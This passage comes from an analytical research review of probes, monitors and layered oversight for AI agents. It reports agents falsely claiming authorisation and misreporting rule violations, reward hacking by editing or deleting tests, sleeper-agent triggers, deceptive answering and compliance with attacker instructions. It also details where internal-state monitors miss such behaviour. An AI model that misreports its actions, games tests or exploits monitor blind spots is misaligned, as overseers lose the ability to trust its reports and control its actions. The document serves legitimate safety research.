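These false reports are better evidence of what the agent knew than the violations themselves, because the agent's command and its result are already in the context when it writes the report. When Fayyazi and colleagues inserted an accurate log of the agent's actions before the report, the share of false reports after late requests fell only from 80% to 71%. Missing information therefore can't explain most of the false reports, though a model might still misread the order of events.

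In published airline tasks, older models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes told the customer something false that made a change look permitted. They did this before 26% of 227 forbidden changes and before none of the 667 allowed ones. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told a customer that a three-day-old booking was less than 24 hours old, then cancelled it with a full refund. Fayyazi and colleagues describe this as fabricating the authorisation. But an agent that honestly got the date wrong would say the same thing, and its mistake would lead it to make the forbidden change.

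Probes predicted false reports less well than violations. Just before the report, a single probe on the agent's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.786 for the text classifier, which used word counts, and 0.656 for the text monitor, a language model that read the agent's text. When the researchers told the agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the probe scored 0.809, only slightly better than the classifier's 0.777, while the monitor scored 0.652.

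Steering along the direction that predicted false reports didn't reduce them. Two versions of the probe, trained on different parts of the data, had nearly perpendicular directions, so neither had found a stable direction for an intention to misreport. Fayyazi and colleagues also generated several reports from the same state and subtracted the average hidden state of the false ones from that of the honest ones. On 110 new episodes from Muse, steering along this difference cut false reports from 71% to 44%, while a random vector of the same size left them at 69%. Steering along it did not help in a later test on episodes where the agents rarely asked for permission afterwards.

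### Signals of reward hacking

An agent can also cheat on the task itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to complete tasks and a reward function scores its attempts. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as getting a high score without doing what the developer intended. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

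In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. It ran Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. This included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions, even though the models' instructions were to solve the problems themselves.

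These rates depend on what counts as reward hacking. A model that copies a remembered solution has broken the instruction, but one that mentions hidden tests in its reasoning may still solve the problem honestly. The highest rates would also leave few honest runs for comparison. If 96% of runs involve hacking, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time.

Goodfire's researchers found the signal by writing simple synthetic code examples and taking the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of them. They then checked which passages of internet text activated this direction most strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another described a machine-learning program that hid information it would need later. Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalise well beyond their training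 data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's reasoning.

The internet passages have little in common with the synthetic code, which suggests that the direction represents something like cheating or gaming a measure. But the passages describe other people and programs that cheated, so the direction can't represent only the model's own intent to cheat. It might also respond when an agent reads a warning against cheating or considers a shortcut and rejects it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, since its *our series b* lists monitors that run alongside a model among the uses of the platform it deploys with customers.

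A better test of intent compares honest and cheating runs on the same problem. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 173,561 runs of Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The model could edit the tests in some runs, and a GPT-5.4 judge looked for shortcuts such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. The researchers then trained monitors in two ways, counting as cheating either every attempted shortcut or only those that passed the visible tests.

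The choice of training labels greatly affected how well monitors detected attempts to cheat. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on attempts separated such attempts from honest runs with AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.998. Monitors trained only on successful shortcuts scored between 0.133 and 0.650 on the same task. Labels based on success depend on whether the attempt worked, not only on what the agent was trying to do, so they count an agent as honest if it deletes one failing test but still fails another.

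Despite these high scores, the probes may be detecting cheating as the model writes it rather than a plan made in advance. Jiang and colleagues read hidden states while the model writes its files, and 98.2% of the shortcuts in the editable setting involved changing the tests. Detecting cheating at that point would be useful to a monitor, but it wouldn't show that the model had judged the change to be cheating.

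In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, GPT-OSS 120b usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before a hack, while Kimi K2.5 did not. Hidden states could therefore be more useful for detecting intent in a model like Kimi, if they encode the plan to cheat.

### Probes that read the situation

A probe can predict an action just by detecting circumstances in which the action is common. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested three methods in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* and found that none gave a reliable warning of harmful behaviour.

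The researchers first took the direction that separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the original model. It separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score didn't cross the alarm threshold in any of 342 cases where a Qwen model continued an unsafe response that the researchers had begun for it. The direction seems to have tracked which version of the model was running. The threshold may also have been wrong for the new inputs, because the alarm count doesn't rule out that unsafe cases still scored higher than safe ones.

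The same problem can affect probes for reward hacking. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm and colleagues report that signals of hacking often appear early in a model's reasoning. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels in that study recorded whether a hacking model or a control model had produced the text, not whether each response contained hacking. A probe that only distinguished between the models would also be expected to produce an early signal. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) reduces this risk by building the monitor on an earlier version of a coding model, without model-generated examples of hacking. The unchanged monitor detected hacking after further training had made it more common.

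Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the last token of the unsafe openings to predict what the model would do next. The hidden states predicted the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When probes were trained on one subject area and tested on another, five of the six combinations gave no improvement. If the model behaves unsafely more often in some areas than in others, much of the 0.801 could come from recognising the area.

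These probes may have performed worse than necessary because they read only a single token. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful answer. Probes that read one token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for probes that combined the strongest signals from all the tokens so far. The single-token predictions were also unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

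But the same experiment also shows that a probe can predict harmful answers well from the situation alone. Some probes learned only to recognise harmful content in existing examples, with no data on how the model responded. For Qwen3-14B, such a probe predicted harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.972 for one trained on the model's own behaviour. Harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests, so a probe may only need to recognise the request to predict the answer.

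In the difficult cases, which made up 3% to 12% of samples, the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that their probes caught about 40% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That is much better than guessing, but it doesn't show whether the probes detected an intention or a harmful request that the reasoning had played down.

Anthropic's earlier *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) has the same limitation. It studied models that researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. A direction built from the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous separated prompts that would cause misbehaviour from those that wouldn't. Because the trigger determines the behaviour in these models, a probe that only detected the trigger would also predict the behaviour. Anthropic left open whether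 the method would work on models that had become deceptive without such training.

In their remaining test, Fomin and colleagues used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model can choose to blackmail someone. They compared two prompts that began identically and found that the hidden states were indistinguishable until the text first differed.

### What the matched tasks can rule out

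Hidden states depend only on the model's weights and the text so far, so no probe can tell two cases apart until their texts differ. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that, in their own tasks, nothing can separate the authorised version from the forbidden one better than chance until the deciding fact appears. Before that point they measured AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51, which also helps check that no other difference between the versions had leaked into the data.

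This design avoids the problem with the Qwen direction because the same model performs both versions of each task. A probe also can't score well just by detecting the subject area, because every comparison is between runs of the same model on the same template. When the comparison is with the authorised version, detecting the type of action doesn't help the probe either.

They also tested whether the probe would work on kinds of rules missing from its training data. The templates fall into eight groups, and the researchers retrained the probe eight times, leaving out one group each time. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing a rule-breaking action from the same action when authorised averaged 0.81 on the omitted group, compared with 0.90 when the training data included every group. It fell only from 0.94 to 0.90 for rules about access, but from 0.97 to 0.64 for limits on cost and service levels.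 The probe transferred better between groups than Fomin and colleagues found between subject areas, although all eight groups come from one benchmark and have a similar format.

The matched tasks can't fully separate the situation from the action, because the two versions differ in the deciding fact, which is part of the situation. A probe that combines the words "stop allowed: no" with a plan the agent has just written will pass the hard comparison. Only the reading taken just after the deciding fact holds the permission constant and comes before the plan. Its AUROC was 0.580.

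The matched tasks also don't establish whether Fayyazi and colleagues' steering acts on permission in particular. In Fomin and colleagues' steering experiments, the effect of emotion directions looked less specific when compared with the effect of directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats, weather, sports and geography. Fayyazi and colleagues compared their steering with random vectors. On Gemma-4, the random vector broke every turn, so it was a weak control. A direction for cats or geography would be a better test of specificity because it would probably leave more of the agent's output intact.

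## Unused knowledge or measurement error

When an agent's action conflicts with what a probe decodes, either the agent failed to use something its model had worked out, or the probe misread the model. The case for unused knowledge rests on four premises:

1. A probe can decode the fact from the model's hidden states.
2. The model computed the fact, and the probe only read it.
3. The fact was available where the model chose the action.
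4. The action was worse than the fact allowed, given the agent's goals.

For the Wi-Fi agent, this means that the hidden states encode that the tap failed, the model inferred the failure from the screen, this information reached the computation that selected "stop", and a second tap would have served the agent's goal better than stopping.

### Testing the four premises

A probe can appear to decode a fact when it is detecting something that usually accompanies it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from grammar, where a probe for grammatical categories may only identify individual words, because particular words tend to belong to particular categories. A probe for failed steps could likewise be detecting difficult tasks.

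The best defence is to change the fact while holding constant whatever usually varies with it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues changed the screen but kept the goal, the question and the agent's record fixed, so their probe can't score well just by recognising a difficult task. The probe can still pick up the wording of the screen, so the best evidence here comes from the phone setting, where no fixed phrase marks failure.

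The probe may also do some of the inference itself. Hidden states contain information about the whole prompt, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples could learn to combine it into an answer the model never reached. Sobotka and colleagues addressed this with the linear predictor described earlier. It used only the game information and did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium and the opponent's type. But probes can do well even on untrained networks, so a comparison with an untrained copy of the model would still be useful.

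Sobotka and colleagues also measured how easily a probe learns the opponent's type. Their measure is the length of the message needed to send the correct labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The receiver trains a probe on the labels so far and uses it to predict the next batch, so the sender only has to correct the probe's errors. If the type is easy to read from the hidden states, the probe learns from a few examples and the message is short. The hidden states shortened the message by a factor of up to 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for gpt-oss-20b.

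The factor was about 1 in the early layers and peaked much later, as we would expect if the model computes the type over successive layers. However, the probe read only the last token, and in the early layers attention may not yet have moved the game history to that token. Some of the rise could come from the history arriving there, without any computation of the type.

Even if the model computed a fact, the part of the model that chooses the action may not be able to use it. Training fixes what each component reads, so the later layers may never have learned to read the direction that a linear probe reads, even if, as Sobotka and colleagues reply, any component could read it. A probe shows that a newly trained reader could use the fact, but it doesn't test whether the model's existing components can. Activation patching does test them, and the patching results of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues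 show that the later layers respond to information about the screen.

A correlation between beliefs and actions is a poor substitute for such a test. In the matrix games, the decoded probability that the opponent would play A had a correlation below 0.15 with Llama's and Qwen3's own probability of playing A. Sobotka and colleagues point out that optimal play would also produce almost no correlation. The payoffs change from game to game, so expecting the opponent to play A favours A in some games and B in others. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the models ignored their beliefs.

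An apparent mistake may also serve a goal that the researcher didn't consider. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, may have steered their models away from maximising points. They tested versions of Qwen3 without this training, but measured only how accurate those versions' beliefs were, so we can't tell from the result why the models chose worse actions.

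A better test is to state the fact to the agent and see what it does. If it then acts well, it has the assumed goal and can work out the right action, so the original error must come from how it found or used the fact. The decision model Jev passed this test in Li and colleagues' experiment. The models in the matrix games failed it, since stating the decoded belief didn't reliably raise their payoffs. They may have had trouble calculating the best reply, or followed a habit such as preferring the letter A.

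### How many apparent gaps are probe errors

A noisy probe will add false gaps even if some gaps are real. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 2% of them contain a real gap, and the probe misreads 10% of all steps at random.

| | Real gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a gap | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Looks consistent | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 apparent gaps, 18 (about 16%) are real. If the probe misread only 1% of steps, there would be about 30 apparent gaps, and two-thirds of them would be real.

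If we know the error rate, we can correct for it. Let g be the true share of gaps and e the share of steps that the probe misreads. A step looks like a gap if it is one and the probe reads it correctly, or if it isn't one and the probe misreads it:

observed = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e = e + g(1 − 2e)

Solving for g gives:

g = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example, g = (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.02, which is the correct value. The formula gives the number of real gaps but doesn't show which of the 116 steps they are.

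The correction is unreliable when gaps are rare. With the same 116 apparent gaps, an assumed error rate of 8% gives an estimate of 4.3%, 11% gives 0.8%, and 12% gives a negative number. Even if e is exactly 10% and the steps are independent, the 95% confidence interval for g runs from about −0.5% to 4.5%, so 1,000 steps aren't enough to rule out a gap rate of zero. At an error rate of 50%, the probe does no better than chance, and the formula gives no estimate because it divides by zero.

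The formula also fails when errors cluster on hard cases. Suppose the probe is always right on 800 easy steps and right half the time on 200 hard ones, so its overall error rate is still 10%. If all 20 real gaps occur on hard steps, the probe will on average detect 10 of them and wrongly flag 90 other steps. That makes 100 apparent gaps, and the formula gives (0.10 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0, although the true rate is 2%. Such clustering is plausible because a confusing screen could easily cause errors in both the agent's actions and the probe's readings.

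Using separate error rates for gaps and other steps would fix this, but to measure them a researcher would already have to know which steps are gaps. Nobody can measure even the overall rate e directly, because researchers test a probe against the true state of the environment, while e is the rate at which the probe misreads the model. If the model misperceives 10% of screens and the probe reads the model perfectly, the probe will be wrong about the environment 10% of the time, although e is zero. Using 10% for e would then hide real gaps. The measured error can also be lower than e, if a probe predicts the environment well from a correlated signal but misreads what the model has concluded.

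In WebShop, the probe separated failed steps from successful ones perfectly, yet decider-4b bought the product after almost every failed step that its record described as a success. Random error can't explain a gap that appears nearly every time.

In the maze, Okcu and colleagues could identify the decisions for which every probe was correct. If probe errors were creating the belief-action gap R, it should be smaller for these decisions. Instead it was about 10% larger before reasoning and 7% larger after. This is some evidence against random probe error, but the decoded beliefs were also more certain in these cases, which can raise R by itself.

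### Planning problems where only the output is right

Sometimes the model's output is right and the probe is wrong. These cases can't come from knowledge that the probe found and the model failed to use, so they can help us estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures to calculate how common they are. The study uses puzzles with formal rules for what each action requires and changes. The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared its prediction with the model's own judgement of the same answer.

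| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The paper gives the two figures for wrong outputs, along with an average accuracy of 0.66 for the probe and 0.50 for the output. The other two figures follow from these by subtraction.

Huang and colleagues call the 32% "externalization failures", meaning that the hidden states supported the right judgement but the model didn't express it. The rest of the table makes this less convincing. If a coin toss had decided each output, the four figures would have been 33%, 33%, 17% and 17%, and the actual figures are all within a percentage point of these. So on average, whether the probe was right was almost unrelated to whether the output was right. This could happen if the models ignored the information in their hidden states, but also if they mostly guessed or gave the same verdict every time.

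The probe must also have been right by luck in many cases. If half of the proposed answers were valid, guessing would be right half the time. A probe that can read the answer in 32% of cases and guesses in the other 68% would then be right in 32% + 34% = 66% of cases, and about half of its correct predictions would be lucky. If that share is the same whether the output is right or wrong, the probe was right by luck in about half of the externalization failures, and the rest make up around 16% of all cases. Subtracting the cases where only the output was right from those where only the probe was right gives the same figure, as it must when the output is right half the time.

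The next table applies the same correction to the four tasks whose two figures both appear in the paper's text. The last column is a rough estimate that depends on the same assumptions.

| Task | Probe accuracy | Only the probe right | After removing lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an action changes | 0.88 | 45.0% | 39% |
| Which facts can become true | 0.71 | 25.2% | 15% |
| Which facts every valid plan needs | about 0.58 | 30.2% | 8% |
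| Which actions can become possible | about 0.58 | 29.7% | 8% |

Unused information is therefore a reasonable explanation for most of the errors about what an action changes, if the probe isn't reading a correlated signal. In the last two tasks, most of the apparent externalization failures could be due to chance.

This correction may remove too much. When only the output is right, the model may have used information that the probe missed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that information can be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Some of the 16% may therefore reflect the probe's limits rather than random error.

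Huang and colleagues also ran a test that could have distinguished missing information from unused information. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts or actions reachable in a puzzle. If the model had lacked the information mainly where the probe was also wrong, the list should have helped most in those cases. The list corrected 14.3% of the errors where the probe had been wrong and 12.2% of those where the probe had been right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test may have been too small to detect a real difference, but its result does not support the idea that the two groups are different kinds of error.

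The list did raise accuracy from 55% to 70% on the task of finding a fact that can or can't become true. So at least some of the model's errors on that task came from missing information.

### Three claims about faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for several relationships, and it's easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. Three claims matter here:

- **The words match the computation.** What the model writes about its decision reflects how it reached that decision.
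- **The action matches the decoded assessment.** The agent does what would be best if the probe's reading were correct.
- **The probe matches what the model uses.** The signal that the probe reads also drives the model's behaviour.

Any of these can hold without the others. In the cloud-bill task, Muse wrote that it was not allowed to stop the cluster, which matched the prohibition in its context, and then stopped it. An action can also match the decoded assessment by coincidence, if the model acts on a different signal that usually agrees with the one the probe reads.

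A belief-action gap measures only how far an action departs from the assessment that a probe decodes. If the probe reads a signal that the model doesn't use, the action may still fit whatever assessment the model acted on.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how closely a probe for truth matches what a model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to approximate each of the model's hidden states as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than the 0.6 expected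 by chance but still a small overlap.

Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and deleting 54 changed it for 27%. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and deleting random ones changed 1%. Yet deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading much more than deleting the shared ones. A probe's reading can therefore change considerably while the model's answer stays the same.

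The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Some of the difference also arises because they chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output.

The result also doesn't show that the probe was measuring the wrong thing, because the probe's score did depend on features that affect behaviour. Deleting the 16 features that contributed most to the score, with each feature's activity taken into account, changed 17.6% of answers. A feature's alignment with the probe's direction was a poor guide to whether it mattered.

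Asking a model what it believes may not be a reliable way to check a probe, because the model's self-reports may depend on different internal signals from those that drive its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how the models described their own risk-taking in questionnaires and how much risk they took in two games. In one game, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. They added each steering vector at the same strength in the questionnaires and the games.

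The table shows in how many combinations of method, model and test the vectors had a clearly larger effect than random ones.

| Source of the steering vector | Self-report changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality profiles | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

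Vectors from task instructions changed both, but their effect on behaviour depended heavily on cues about quantity, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions for such shortcuts, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), compared with 74% for vectors from the model's own choices.

The steering directions that changed self-report were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behaviour. Combining one of each moved self-report and behaviour the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report direction moved them opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk.

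Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the gap lies in the model's representations and is not just an effect of how researchers ask the questions. Their evidence for separate directions is good, but the separation may not be between words and actions as such. Vectors built from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. If a single internal signal for risk-taking drove behaviour, we would expect much more transfer. Each vector may mainly affect outputs that resemble the examples used to build it.

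The study measures a disposition and looks at single decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about whether an agent uses a fact encoded in its hidden states. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's own account as confirmation that a probe has found what drives the model's actions.

### Patterns that separate the explanations

Four explanations can account for much of the disagreement between probes and actions, and they predict different results when researchers repeat the measurement or change the input.

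| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Random probe error | Probes trained on different data flag mostly different steps |
| Recurring bias in the action | Across matched inputs, the decoded fact stays correct while the action keeps following the same irrelevant feature |
| Override in later layers | The fact influences the choice in the middle layers, but other information outweighs it later, and removing that information restores the right action |
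| Correlated signal | The probe fails when the fact and its usual companion come apart |

A second probe can remove some random error. In the example with 1,000 steps, suppose two probes each misread 10% of steps independently. The two probes would agree in flagging about 26 steps, and about 16 of those would be real gaps, compared with 18 out of 116 for one probe. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because two probes that read the same hidden states tend to make the same mistakes.

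Random error is most plausible as an explanation of the planning results for the two tasks with the least accurate probes. It is a poor explanation for the task about what an action changes, where the probe was right 88% of the time. The study doesn't show which of the other explanations applies to that task.

In the matrix games, the models repeatedly favored the action labeled A. Random probe error wouldn't produce this preference, and the probes remained about as accurate when Sobotka and colleagues swapped the action labels. However, the preference explains only part of the payoff that the models lost. Gemma's preference for familiar buttons is a similar bias, and probe error can't explain it because that experiment used no probe.

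In the maze experiments, the model has a recurring bias toward moving right when it hasn't yet reasoned. After it reasons, though, some of the remaining gap between its assessment and its moves may come from random sampling of moves or from the poorly fitting values that Okcu and colleagues inferred. Their activation edits mostly failed to control the move, so the edits don't show where in the model the gap arises.

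Later layers overriding the model's internal assessment best explains the WebShop failures that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues studied. The record gained influence late in the computation, and deleting it made purchases after failed steps rare. In the phone tasks, deleting the record barely helped, so override can't fully explain those failures.

Unused knowledge is hard to distinguish from a correlated signal. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) treats high probe accuracy as a sign of a confound in the data if changing the feature rarely changes the model's output. But unused knowledge would produce the same result, because the probe would detect the fact even though the model didn't act on it. To separate the two, researchers need inputs in which the fact changes but the signals that usually correlate with it don't, or the reverse.

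The early predictions of whole-task failure may reflect task difficulty, which is correlated with failure, at least for the two coding models that researchers tested within tasks. The probes that Fomin and colleagues trained on unsafe openings may also have picked up a correlated signal, since they rarely worked outside the subject area of their training data.

The rule-breaking results differ between models. Random error or a correlated signal probably doesn't explain most of Muse's violations, because its hidden states and written reasoning usually both reflected the prohibition. Muse may still have prioritized finishing the task over following the rule. When gpt-oss broke a rule, the deciding fact was almost never decodable, so the probe that predicted its violations was probably detecting a correlated signal.

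## What the gaps mean for monitors that read internals

A gap between an agent's internal assessment and its action can help or mislead a monitor that reads the agent's hidden states. If those states encode a failure that the agent doesn't act on, the monitor can catch a mistake that the agent's report doesn't reveal. For example, the WebShop probe detected failed steps that decider-4b's own output barely reflected.

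But a gap also means that the agent can act against what a probe decodes, so a reassuring reading may be a poor guide to what the agent will do. For example, an overseer who relied on the probe for the deciding fact would have missed nearly all of gpt-oss's violations.

### Four combinations of reading and action

In the Wi-Fi case, the probe can indicate that the tap worked or that it failed, and the agent can stop or tap again.

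| Probe indicates | Agent | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | stops | Either the agent ignored a failure that its hidden states encode, or the probe is wrong |
| Failure | taps again | The tap probably failed, and the agent is already dealing with it |
| Success | stops | The task may be done, but the probe may have missed a failure, or the model may have misread the screen |
| Success | taps again | The agent may have noticed something the probe missed, or it may be repeating itself for no reason |

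A monitor is most useful when the probe indicates failure but the agent stops. The overseer can then check the outcome directly, without settling whether the model "knew" about the failure. If the task was to turn on Wi-Fi, for example, the overseer can look at the switch. This check is worth making before concluding that the agent ignored something, because random probe errors can produce many of these conflicts.

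If the agent taps again after the probe indicates failure, blocking the tap would only interrupt the recovery. EviGate avoids this by vetoing only decisions to commit. If the agent taps again after the probe indicates success, the case is worth saving because it may reveal a kind of failure that the probe can't detect, just as the map probe in the small mazes missed information that the agent used.

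When the probe indicates success and the agent stops, nothing looks wrong. How far this should reassure an overseer depends on how often the monitor misses real trouble:

odds of trouble after a calm reading = odds before × (share of bad cases missed / share of good cases passed)

If a monitor misses 10% of bad cases and passes 90% of good ones, a pass divides the odds of trouble by nine. But those rates may not hold for a new kind of problem. In the AgentDojo test, the original probe flagged 10% of normal actions but only 7% of those that gpt-oss took on an attacker's instructions. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of trouble by 0.93/0.90, or about 1.03, so it gave no assurance.

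If the model misread the screen, even a perfect probe will detect no problem, and only a check of the environment will catch the mistake.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of forbidden actions and 10% of permitted ones. These rates are realistic for a good probe on familiar tasks. The probe that Fayyazi and colleagues tested flagged, just before the tool call, 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of the same actions when they were authorised. The share of the monitor's flags that are correct depends on how common forbidden actions are.

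| In 1,000 actions | 50 forbidden | 5 forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions flagged | 45 | 4.5 |
| Permitted actions flagged | 95 | 99.5 |
| Total flags | 140 | 104 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 4.3% |
| Forbidden actions missed | 5 | 0.5 |

The monitor's AUROC would be the same in both columns, but about a third of its flags are right when there are 50 forbidden actions, compared with only about one in 23 when there are five.

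When forbidden actions are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few violations does. If 5 of 1,000 actions are forbidden, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the permitted ones, 4.3% of its flags are correct. Catching every forbidden action would raise that share to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 31%.

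This problem is hard to see in test sets that contain many violations. Fayyazi and colleagues tested their interventions on about 200 forbidden and 200 authorised cases per model. With equal numbers of forbidden and authorised actions, 90% of the flags from the monitor in the example would be correct.

### Blocking an action or checking it again

Whether to block a flagged action depends on the harm it could do and the cost of stopping legitimate work. If p is the chance that the flag is right, blocking makes sense when

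p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of blocking a permitted action

If 32% of a monitor's alarms are correct, automatic blocking is worthwhile only when a correct block prevents at least about twice as much harm as a mistaken block causes. If only 4.3% are correct, it has to prevent about 22 times as much. Automatic blocking could still be sensible for deleting a production database, but not for sending a routine email.

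False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent takes 20 permitted actions and each has an independent 10% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88%. A monitor that blocked every flagged action would interrupt most such tasks.

Sending flagged actions to a second check is usually a better use of a cheap monitor. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of forbidden actions and wrongly stops 10% of permitted ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's:

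| In 1,000 actions | 50 forbidden | 5 forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to the second check | 140 | 104 |
| Forbidden actions stopped | 40.5 | 4.05 |
| Permitted actions stopped | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Share of stopped actions that were forbidden | 81% | 29% |

The two checks together stop 81% of forbidden actions, down from 90%, but they interrupt a tenth as much legitimate work. A person who looks up the permission in the company's records is a better second check than another probe, because probes on the same hidden states tend to share mistakes.

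Fayyazi and colleagues tested a policy of this kind. The first time the probe flags an action in an episode, the program steers the agent and has it rewrite that turn. If the probe flags a later action, the program requests an approver's permission before the action runs. Because the program makes the request, the agent can't act first and ask afterwards. In episodes restarted just before Gemma-4's decision, the policy cut violations from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all its authorised work.

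The approver in that test was simulated and applied the scenario's own permission rule, so it was always right. The researchers also tried a language model as the approver, with unclear cases passed to a person. This kept the gain for Gemma-4, and the person had to see 25% of the requests.

Developers also combine monitors in practice. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring. The layers above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

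A layered system can't catch violations that its first layer misses. Checking some unflagged actions at random helps only a little when violations are rare. In the example with 50 forbidden actions, the monitor leaves 860 actions unflagged, including five forbidden ones. Randomly checking 5% of the unflagged actions would cover 43 of them and find a missed violation in about one of every four batches of 1,000. Planting known violations would measure the miss rate faster, but only for the kinds of violation that testers think of.

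### The same score in different situations

In the example so far, a flag means the same thing in every situation. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested this assumption in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, using a monitor for reward hacking. They modified ALFWorld so that the agent could choose an easy grader or claim that the task was complete, then fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on harmless data, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. The monitor scored each token of the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1 by how closely its hidden state resembled those of the reward-hacking version.

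| Training data | Average activation score | Steps with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Control (harmless only) | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Hack (reward hacking only) | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The Hack version had the highest score but rarely exploited the environment, doing so less often than Mix10, which had the lowest score. The last column probably counts each exploit twice. Its figures are about double the rates of choosing the easy grader, and the 184 exploits in the prediction data match the lower rates. Halving the column gives 22.5% for Mix50 and about 1% for Hack, which leaves the contrast unchanged.

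Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score identifies a general tendency, which leads to an exploit only in some situations. The score may instead mostly track which version of the model is running, because they trained the monitor to separate the Control and Hack versions. Jiang and colleagues identified this weakness in the earlier study that introduced the monitor.

They also tried to predict the agent's next action from information available one step earlier. They measured how much each predictor improved on the average precision of random ranking. Average precision is higher when a predictor gives its highest scores to real cases. Context here includes the step number, the type of the previous action and how much reasoning the agent was allowed. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each next token.

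| Information used | Any bad action: AUROC | Gain | Exploit: AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 0.565 | 0.020 | 0.769 | 0.109 |
| Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | – | – |
| Activation score and entropy | – | – | 0.744 | 0.131 |
| All internal signals and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 0.756 | 0.111 |

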